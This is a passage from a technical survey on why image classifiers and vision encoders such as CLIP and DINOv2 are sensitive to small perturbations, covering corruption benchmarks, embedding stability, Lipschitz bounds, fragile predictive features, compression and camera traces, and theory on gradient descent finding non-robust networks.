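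Two other remedies achieve exact shift invariance under restricted conditions. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It matched the accuracy of a network with subsampling, at about 80%, but the method requires too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a layer that chooses its sampling grid from the feature values, so the grid moves with the image. Its tests use shifts in which pixels leaving one side return on the other, whereas a moving camera brings new content into the frame.

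### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

For several years, two test sets by Hendrycks and Dietterich were the usual way to measure this kind of robustness. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. They include three kinds of noise, several blurs, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. For one corruption, a network's corruption error is

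(E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are its error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. However, ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of progress in accuracy had hardly changed how much accuracy a network loses when the image deteriorates.

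ImageNet-P tests small perturbations more directly. It contains the short sequences of slightly altered frames used to calculate the flip probability, and covers ten kinds of change. The flip rate divides a network's flip probability by AlexNet's to adjust for how hard each sequence is. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58%. In Zhang's figures, which are not divided by AlexNet's, ResNet-50's label changed between neighbouring frames 4.9% of the time when the picture slid by one pixel, and 11.3% when its scale changed slightly. Small amounts of Gaussian noise changed the label in 14.0% of comparisons with the clean image. The average over all ten kinds of change was 7.9%, which Zhang's blur reduced to 6.9%. The blur also lowered the error rate on JPEG-compressed images in ImageNet-C from 46.3% to 42.8%.

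ImageNet-C remains in use, though its upper severity levels go beyond small perturbations. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. In its tests, CLIP's accuracy fell visibly from level 3 onwards under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its encoder, Meta's successor to DINOv2, had the best ImageNet-C result in a comparison that included SigLIP 2. The classifiers were trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

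High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness to noise. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares three encoders trained on images and text, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six practical settings. ALIGN was very accurate on clean images, but its accuracy at recognising people fell almost to chance under mild noise, while CLIP and SigLIP held up.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the corruption error to models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions about corrupted images, Qwen3-VL-30B made 56 to 71% as many errors as the reference model, Gemma-3-12B, depending on the type of corruption. On a harder set, all the models tested made 85 to 102% as many errors as a different reference model. These percentages aren't comparable with those of 2019, which used AlexNet as the reference. Like the older ones, they partly reflect accuracy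 on clean images.

### How far the embeddings of current encoders move

Liu and colleagues measured embeddings directly, in four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders, under nine distortions. For each image and distortion, they computed the embeddings of the original and of copies at several strengths, and looked for the smallest ball that contains them all:

minimise r such that, for some centre c, ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖₂ ≤ r for every strength k.

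Here P(x, k) is the image x after the distortion at strength k. The radius r is 0 if the embedding never moves, and it can't exceed 1, because a ball of radius 1 contains every unit-length vector.

Suppose the embeddings of a photograph A and two compressed copies, B and C, are 0.10 apart for A and B, 0.08 for B and C, and 0.16 for A and C. The smallest ball containing all three must have a radius r of at least 0.08, because it contains A and C. A ball of that radius centred halfway between A and C also contains B, so r is 0.08. If all three distances were 0.16, B would lie outside that ball, and the smallest ball would touch all three points, with a radius of 0.16/√3, or about 0.092. Half the largest distance is 0.08 in both cases, but r also depends on whether the embeddings scatter in several directions.

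Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L/14, two vision transformers of the same size. The distance between the two versions of an image that are furthest apart must be between √2 and 2 times the radius, so this distance averaged between 0.12 and 0.17 for CLIP and between 0.05 and 0.08 for DINOv2. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger average radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Its radius was also larger under frost and elastic stretching, but smaller under noise, fog, glass blur and changes in brightness or contrast.

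The same distance can mean different things for different encoders, so raw radii are only roughly comparable. But a difference in scale would make the same encoder look more stable under every distortion, so it can't explain the reversal. CLIP and DINOv2 seem to be sensitive to different distortions.

Liu and colleagues could compare designs more directly within each model family. CLIP's transformers were more stable than its convolutional ResNets of similar size under all nine distortions. Larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger of the two DINOv2 encoders was more stable.

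The next table gives the effect on accuracy, averaged over the strengths. The CLIP column uses ViT-L/14 with text descriptions of the classes and no further training. The DINOv2 column uses the larger ViT-g/14 with a trained one-layer classifier, so the columns differ in model size and classification method as well as in how the encoder was trained.

| Distortion | Range of strengths | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
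| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | quality 30 to 70 | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Brightness | 0.1 to 0.5 | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | factor 0.3 to 0.7 | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Defocus blur | disk 1 to 5 | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Elastic stretching | 0.01 to 0.05 | 63.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
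| Fog | density 0.5 to 2.5 | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Frost | weight 0.2 to 0.6 | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | σ 0.02 to 0.10 | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Glass blur | σ 0.2 to 1.0 | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

For DINOv2 on Food101 under frost, the paper's text gives an accuracy loss of 3.3 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by 9.1. Accuracy losses understate how many labels changed, since some images move from a wrong label to the right one or to another wrong one. Across the nine distortions, the correlations between average radius and accuracy loss were between 0.89 and 0.94.

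Several of these distortions are large. A contrast factor of 0.3 removes 70% of every pixel's deviation from the mean, and a brightness change of 0.5 is half the full range. Noise with σ = 0.10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 39 on a 224 × 224 image. The upper settings of fog and frost can cover part of the scene, and strong blur destroys detail that a person would also need. JPEG compression and the weaker settings of noise and blur are much closer to changes that a person would not notice. The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to how much it harms a model, since CLIP lost only 1.1 points on ImageNet under the contrast reduction.

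None of the nine distortions shifts, crops or resizes the whole picture, so the results don't show whether encoders still have the problem that Azulay and Weiss measured. A vision transformer such as ViT-L/14 first cuts the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, so a one-pixel shift changes the content of every square.

In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) added Gaussian noise to 800 real photographs and, at each noise level, compared the embeddings from a smaller DINOv2 encoder with those of the clean versions. At σ = 0.01, under three steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the mean cosine similarity was 0.995, equivalent to a distance of 0.10. At σ = 0.05 it was 0.947, or a distance of 0.33, and at σ = 0.3 it was 0.389, or 1.11. Similarity also varied with the source of the image. At σ = 0.05, it averaged 0.811 for pictures generated by BigGAN and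 0.957 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

How alarming such numbers look depends partly on the scale. *Align & Invert* (2025) concludes from 100 ImageNet images that DINOv2 features are fairly robust to blur and low resolution, because they stay similar even when the images are visibly degraded. Liu and colleagues call the same family generally non-robust, but their radius of 0.146 under defocus blur implies distances of 0.21 to 0.29, which correspond to cosine similarities of roughly 0.96 to 0.98. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of scale, though *Align & Invert* also compares features of image patches rather than whole-image embeddings. DINOv2's loss of accuracy under defocus blur, 4.4 points, is easier to interpret than either distance or cosine similarity.

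Liu and colleagues (April 2026) present their work as the first systematic study of how foundation models withstand common perturbations. This claim is hard to sustain for accuracy. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* had appeared ten months earlier and included both corruption errors and flip rates. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), published a month before Liu and colleagues' paper, cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models under ten types of corruption. It also cites Bao and colleagues, who found that CLIP's image embeddings move closer together as corruption grows, both within and between classes. Liu and colleagues discuss none of these studies. Their contribution seems narrower. They follow each image's embedding over a range of perturbation strengths, in both CLIP and DINOv2, and relate its movement to the accuracy of systems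 built on the embeddings.

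## How a small change grows inside a network

Each layer of a network may enlarge the change it receives from the previous layer. If eight successive layers each tripled the length of a change, it would end up 6,561 times as long. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this growth in AlexNet.

### A limit for each layer

Write φₖ(x) for the output of layer k when its input is x. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number Lₖ for which

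‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

holds for every input x and every change r. If one layer enlarges a change at most 2.75 times and the next at most 10 times, the two together enlarge it at most 27.5 times. The product of all the Lₖ is therefore an upper limit for the whole network.

AlexNet's rectified layers compute max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of fixed offsets. The offsets are the same for x and x + r, so they cancel, and the two results differ by Wr before rectification. Setting negative values to zero can't move two numbers further apart. For example, 3 and −1 differ by 4, but become 3 and 0, which differ by 3. The layer therefore multiplies the length of a change by at most the largest singular value of W.

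A convolutional layer is also a matrix, but a very large one. Because its filters are the same at every position, the Fourier transform splits this matrix into many small ones. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, which aliases 16 frequencies onto each other, so each small matrix has 96 rows (one per filter) and 48 columns (3 colour channels × 16 frequencies). The largest singular value among the small matrices is the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input.

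| AlexNet layer | Upper limit | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Class scores | 4 | 792,792 |

The limit is about 198,000 for the 4,096-feature embedding and 790,000 for the class scores. These products omit contrast normalisation, which can add its own factor, and count max-pooling as a factor of 1. Avant and Morgansen (2021) point out in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that 1 is correct only if the pooling windows don't overlap. When 3 × 3 windows move two positions at a time, a single value can be the largest in four windows. Pooling then copies any change in that value to four outputs, which doubles the length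 of the change. Three such layers would raise a network's limit eightfold.

### What a large limit leaves open

A small limit L would guarantee stability. Avant and Morgansen show that a label can't change while L‖r‖ is less than the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2. For a gap of 10 and L = 1, no perturbation shorter than 7.1 could change the label. With L = 792,792, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.000009. The smallest possible change to one pixel value in an 8-bit image is about 440 times that length, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

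But a large limit doesn't prove that a network is unstable, because a change reaches the limit only if it arrives at every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every change unchanged. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) presents SeqLip, a method that accounts for some of these mismatches by analysing neighbouring layers in pairs. But when Avant and Morgansen ran SeqLip on PyTorch's separately trained AlexNet, it gave an estimate of 174 million.

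Their own method considers only perturbations of one image up to a given length. It computes the highest value each unit could reach and drops any unit that would stay at zero. For one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the length up to which perturbations provably can't change the label, from 0.00039 to 0.0042. The shortest perturbation their attacks found that did change the label had a length of 2.6, about 600 times more, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between 0.0042 and 2.6.

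### The worst direction and a random one

For a small change around one image, a linear formula describes the response of the network:

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Jr.

The Jacobian J has one row for each output and one column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that pixel value. In a network of weighted sums, rectification and max-pooling, multiplying J by the input change gives the exact output change until the input change switches a unit on or off or alters which value is largest in a pooling window. Beyond that point the product is only an estimate, so the Jacobian alone generally can't guarantee stability.

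J stretches a change in the worst direction by its largest singular value, s₁. It typically stretches a change in a random direction by ‖J‖_F/√n, where n is the number of input entries and the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. To derive this, let v be a random vector of length 1 with n entries. The entries are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1/n, so the mean of ‖Jv‖² is ‖J‖_F²/n.

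If J has rank one, its only nonzero singular value is s₁, so ‖J‖_F = s₁. A perturbation in the worst direction then changes the output √n times as much as a random perturbation of the same size, which is a factor of 388 for n = 150,528. J has rank one whenever the output is a single number, such as the difference between two class scores or the distance between an image's embedding and a stored one.

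A whole embedding can move in many directions, which reduces the factor. An embedding of 4,096 features has at most 4,096 nonzero singular values. If all were equal, a perturbation in the worst direction would change the embedding only about six times as much as a random one of the same size. The factor for an embedding of this size lies between 6 and 388, depending on how unequal the singular values are.

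Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ should move an embedding by about σ‖J‖_F, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian. Zhou and Wang found that noise with σ = 0.01 moved DINOv2 embeddings by 0.10, which implies a norm of roughly 10. This noise has a length of about σ√n, or 3.9 for a 224 × 224 image. A perturbation in the worst direction would need a length of only 0.01 to move the embedding equally far if J had rank one, or 0.2 if the response were spread evenly over 400 directions.

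The linear formula also predicts a distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.05 and 3 at σ = 0.3, although two unit-length embeddings can be at most 2 apart. Zhou and Wang's results correspond to distances of only 0.33 and 1.11. The formula is therefore already inaccurate at σ = 0.05, at least for random noise.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the strength of the worst direction with a single weighted sum, w·x. As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the sum. The total increase is

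ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 in each pixel value, the sum rises by 5.9. If the signs of the changes were random, most of them would cancel, and the sum would typically shift by only 0.015.

The argument requires neither depth nor nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through an S-shaped function. They trained the model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. They argue that deep networks have the same weakness because designers keep them nearly linear to make training easier. Rectified units are linear on either side of zero, and even sigmoid networks mostly operate where the curve is almost straight.

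According to the formula εmn, the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, n, as long as the average weight, m, stays the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) object in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average weight doesn't stay the same. Networks usually start training with weights of around 1/√n in size, so that a unit with more inputs doesn't produce larger outputs. The effect then grows in proportion to ε√n. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies n by 49, but the possible shift by only 7.

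Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this √n growth also holds for untrained deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers. The proof assumes independent random weights of the usual size, and rectified units that block half of their inputs regardless of the weights. It doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50. Because training makes the weights depend on each other, the researchers tested trained networks separately.

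For this test, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average sum of the absolute gradient entries grew with √n, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD, but clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training strong enough to remove the dependence on image size also began to reduce accuracy. The dependence was similar for ImageNet photographs of 256 pixels per side and smaller versions of them. However, the attacks on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images had a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one 8-bit step, where a linear approximation should work well.

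The effect of depth is harder to establish. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies untrained ReLU networks whose layers preserve the length of their input on average. With one hidden layer and n inputs, the Lipschitz constant is of order √n. With more layers, the lower bound is still of order √n, but the upper bound has a factor of about 4.2 for every hidden layer. For eight hidden layers, these factors multiply to about 105,000, so the true constant might hardly increase with depth or might increase enormously. The lower bound also requires each layer's width to be at least a constant times n times the square of the number of hidden layers. For eight hidden layers and 150,528 inputs, the minimum width is 9.6 million times that constant.

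### Random noise and flat boundaries

Noise changes a label when it pushes an image across a decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the distance to this boundary in the worst direction and in a random one. If the boundary is flat and the input has n dimensions, a random perturbation must be about √n times as long as the worst one to cross it. An attacker who can combine only m randomly drawn directions needs a perturbation √(n/m) times as long as the worst one. If m is 1% of n, this is ten times as long, so mostly random noise can be dangerous even when someone controls only a small part of it.

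The prediction was accurate for the four classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested on 1,000 images each. With 1% of the directions available, the shortest successful perturbation of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, averaged 10.4 times the worst-case length. The largest deviation from the prediction was for LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, where the average was 11 times. In another demonstration, an attacker who could only combine faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions changed an image's label to "pineapple" without a visible difference.

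There is less evidence for the full factor of √n in deep networks. The proof covers a curved boundary only if a large ball can touch it from either side without crossing it. The ball's radius must be at least 5n/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is 500 times the distance when m is 1% of n, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction (m = 1) at n = 150,528. Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure this curvature directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost straight except where they met. The boundaries appeared flat enough for m = n/1000, but they would have to be about 150 times flatter for a single direction.

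The MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues also deviate from the flat-boundary model. For their sigmoid network with 100 units in each hidden layer, the average length of a successful perturbation was about 1.6. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would almost never cross a flat boundary at that distance, because its component towards the boundary would have to exceed five standard deviations. Yet this noise caused errors on 5% of the digits. Those digits may lie much closer to a boundary than average, or the boundaries near them may curve.

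Ordinary distortions, such as resizing or a one-pixel shift, change a picture along its edges. A network's filters respond to edges, so these changes may have more effect than random noise of the same length, even though they are not chosen to mislead the network. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to correlated noise and to rounding errors from quantisation, which are closer to what image software produces.

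### Growth from layer to layer

To follow a perturbation through a network, one can compare the change at each layer with the size of the layer's output:

‖hₖ(x + r) − hₖ(x)‖ / ‖hₖ(x)‖,

where hₖ(x) is the output after the first k layers. Without the division, a layer that multiplied everything by ten would seem to amplify the perturbation, even though it amplified the rest of the image just as much.

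Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that networks progressively enlarge adversarial perturbations, which they call the error amplification effect. This is a problem for denoisers, networks that try to remove a perturbation before classification. A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels leaves a small part of the perturbation behind, and *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that the classifier then amplifies it until the label is wrong again. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their denoiser to reduce the difference between the clean and denoised images in the classifier's top layers instead, and report that this made it very robust.

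The growth is also visible in pictures of individual filters' outputs. Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, show that adversarial images produce noise-like activity in regions without relevant content, although the perturbations are hard to see. Adding operations that suppress this noise made the network more robust, which suggests that the noise contributes to the errors. *First line of defense* (2024) shows similar noise in the first layer of ResNet-50, but its perturbations, with a budget of 16/255, are large enough to see. Such pictures don't provide a growth rate, and Xie and colleagues found noise levels hard to compare between networks with different designs or training.

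The embedding attack by Sabour and colleagues and the one-pixel shifts studied by Azulay and Weiss also had more effect at later layers than at early ones.

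## Why training produces features that small changes can move

Ordinary training lowers a loss that doesn't measure how easily a small change to the input could alter a feature, so a fragile feature can lower the loss as much as a stable one if it predicts the label equally well. Researchers disagree about whether the fragility comes from the images themselves, the high dimension of the input, which solutions gradient descent finds, or the limited room in the embedding.

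### Predictive patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, for example how furry the animal in it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to have a mean of zero, a feature is useful if

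E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile.

Accurate classifiers can depend on such features even in simple problems. Suppose each image has two independent measurements with bell-shaped distributions. The first averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so it adds 250 times the first to 4 times the second. A typical image of the positive class scores 25 + 4 = 29. Lowering the first measurement by 0.12 brings the score to −1 and changes the label. A classifier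 that used only the second measurement would withstand a change of almost 1 on a typical image. However, it would misclassify 2.3% of clean images, compared with fewer than one in a million for a classifier that used only the first.

To find out whether real images contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appear mislabelled. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as another class, then gave it that class as its label. For example, an image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

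| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the new label depends on the original class, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would call clean dogs cats and score close to zero, so whatever it learned about real cats must have come from the perturbations. The random version is a little less clear because faint traces of robust features in the perturbations can account for a small part of that version's accuracy, as Gabriel Goh found in a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues.

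Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from a training set. For each image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same embedding as x. The method resembles the embedding attack by Sabour and colleagues, but without a limit on the perturbation. The new image should contain the features that the robust network uses for x, while its other features come from the unrelated image and don't predict x's label. A network trained normally on these images was accurate on clean test images and withstood attacks fairly well. When they repeated the procedure with the embeddings of an ordinary network, the network trained on the new images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

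This account may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images may learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also, after ordinary training, more vulnerable to perturbations built on the ResNet-50.

But some adversarial examples don't work this way. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that change the label one network assigns but don't transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to recognise clean images. These perturbations apparently exploit peculiarities of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but claim that a network will remain vulnerable as long as training lets it use fragile features, even without those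 other causes.

### Traces of compression and cameras

Some predictive but fragile features have a known origin, such as image compression. If photographs of one class tend to have a certain JPEG quality, the compression pattern helps predict that class. Resaving a photograph at a different quality then changes this pattern without changing the scene.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 encoders. They saved ImageNet images with six combinations of JPEG settings, at quality levels of 75 to 95, and trained a one-layer classifier to recognise the setting from the embedding. The classifier was more than 80% accurate with some encoders trained on images and text, the group that includes CLIP, compared with 17% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions,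 generally retained the least information about processing. Liu and colleagues similarly found that JPEG compression moved CLIP's embeddings about twice as far as DINOv2's.

The traces can make an image search rank a wrong picture first because it came from the same type of camera as the query. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each to search for the other. Some encoders almost always found the right picture when all the stored pictures came from the other type of camera. The success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85% when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query.

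The effect depends on which images share a trace. When all stored images had one processing setting and the query had another, nearest-neighbour classification was usually only slightly less accurate than when all settings matched. Accuracy fell much more when images of the wrong classes shared the query's setting and images of the right class didn't. A test that compresses every query in the same way can therefore miss the problem.

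Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trace this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. They measure the association between an image's class and its JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to processing, but their training also differed in other ways.

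Both associations are weak, and some of their strength may be due to chance. Even if class and setting were unrelated, a data set with K classes and N images would have a Cramér's V of about √((K − 1)/N), or 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values aren't corrected for this, the true associations are weaker than they appear, though the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet-1k.

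A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Cramér's V between class and setting is then roughly p. As p increased, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from ResNet-50's features and interfered more with recognising the content. Resizing and the make of camera also became easier to predict, although the experiment hadn't altered them. Strong correlations reduced accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images compressed according to the same rule, as one would expect if the network used compression as a shortcut.

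In the ResNet-50 trained on the original images, information about JPEG settings was easiest to recover after the third of five blocks and became harder to recover after that. In the network trained with strong correlations between JPEG settings and class, it kept getting easier to recover towards the output. Training on ordinary images seems to make the deeper layers discard most of this information, unless it helps to predict the class.

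Captions can have the same effect as labels. Stojnić and colleagues grouped about 40 million captioned web images by topic and found, for instance, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained CLIP-style networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topics and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type interfered most with image search in networks trained on the subset with the strongest association.

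Random changes to the training images make the shortcut less reliable. Adding blur to ResNet-50's usual training reduced its sensitivity to processing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Ramos and colleagues had found a similar reduction in sensitivity when they trained a CLIP-type encoder with these changes.

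Stojnić and colleagues also reduced the sensitivity of finished encoders by adding one linear layer. They alternated between training a classifier to recognise JPEG settings and adjusting the layer to make the classifier fail, while keeping the new embeddings close to the old ones. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, although they trained it using only JPEG settings. On unusual test images, it helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes made DINOv2 less accurate.

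The explanation doesn't cover every encoder. SigLIP retains less information about JPEG settings than some similar encoders, even though it is trained without strong random changes. The clearest effects also appear at correlations far above 0.067, so they don't show how much of an ordinary network's instability comes from such traces.

### Distances in high dimensions

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Spheres*, and Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A sphere shows how such an argument works. Take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and mark any half of its surface. The share of the surface that lies further than t from the marked half is at most about

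exp(−nt²/2).

For n = 150,528 and t = 0.01, this is 0.05%. If the images of one class were spread evenly over the sphere, and a classifier gave that class's label to at most half of the surface, then at least 99.95% of the images would be misclassified or lie within 1% of the sphere's radius from a point with a different label, whatever the training method.

The implied distance looks realistic for photographs. A uniform mid-grey image of 224 × 224 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 194, and 1% of that is 1.9. Szegedy and colleagues needed perturbations with an average length of about 2.5 to change AlexNet's label.

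But the 0.05% figure depends on images being spread evenly over the sphere. If their density is up to V times that of an even spread, the share of images that might be safe rises to V × 0.05%. Once V reaches about 1,900, the argument guarantees nothing at this distance. With a longer perturbation, the argument would hold for a larger V, but the density of real photographs may exceed any limit, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In the extreme case of pictures enlarged by copying each pixel, all images lie in a part of the sphere with zero area, so no finite V is large enough.

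The Gaussian noise result in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* avoids this difficulty for noisy copies of a photograph, because the noise spreads the copies evenly.

### Fragile solutions preferred by gradient descent

Training may not find a robust network even when one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs have d entries and length √d, and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

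They first show that a robust network exists if it has at least one hidden unit per training example. Each unit responds to only one example, and changing the label of any example takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d. The next step concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. According to earlier theorems, once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, the weights θ grow in a direction that meets the first-order conditions of this problem:

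minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where N(xᵢ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. In other words, gradient flow tends towards small weights that still separate the classes clearly. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network meeting these conditions is fragile. If each class makes up a fixed share of the m examples, a perturbation of length around √(d/m) changes the label of every one of them.

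An example from the paper, with d = 10,000, shows why small weights can be fragile. Each of the 10,000 training examples has a single nonzero entry of 100, and half the examples belong to each class. In the robust network, hidden unit j multiplies entry j by 0.02 and subtracts 1. For the example whose entry j is 100, it outputs 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. The other units are at −1 before rectification, so each outputs 0 until its entry rises by more than 50.

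A second network has weights of 0.01 and subtracts nothing. Each unit still outputs 1 for its own example, and the smaller weights make this the better solution to the minimisation problem. But all the other units are at zero, so any increase in their entries activates them. Raising the 5,000 entries that belong to the opposite class by 0.04 each adds 5,000 × 0.0004 = 2 to the evidence for that class. This perturbation has length 2.8 and changes the output from 1 to −1, whereas the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

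In this proof, the same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works on every training example. Because it depends only on the training data, it also works on every network that gradient flow could reach. Similar perturbations exist in practice: universal perturbations work on many inputs, and transferable perturbations work on more than one network.

The theorem applies only when there are few training examples relative to the number of input dimensions, d. It allows at most about d/3 examples if they are exactly perpendicular, and closer to √d if they are random. An extension allows larger data sets, provided that the examples closest to the decision boundary meet the theorem's conditions. The proof covers only training examples, although Vardi and colleagues expect robustness on new images to be even harder to achieve.

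In experiments that went beyond these limits, they trained networks on random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples for d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's labels for all of these. With as many examples as dimensions, increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

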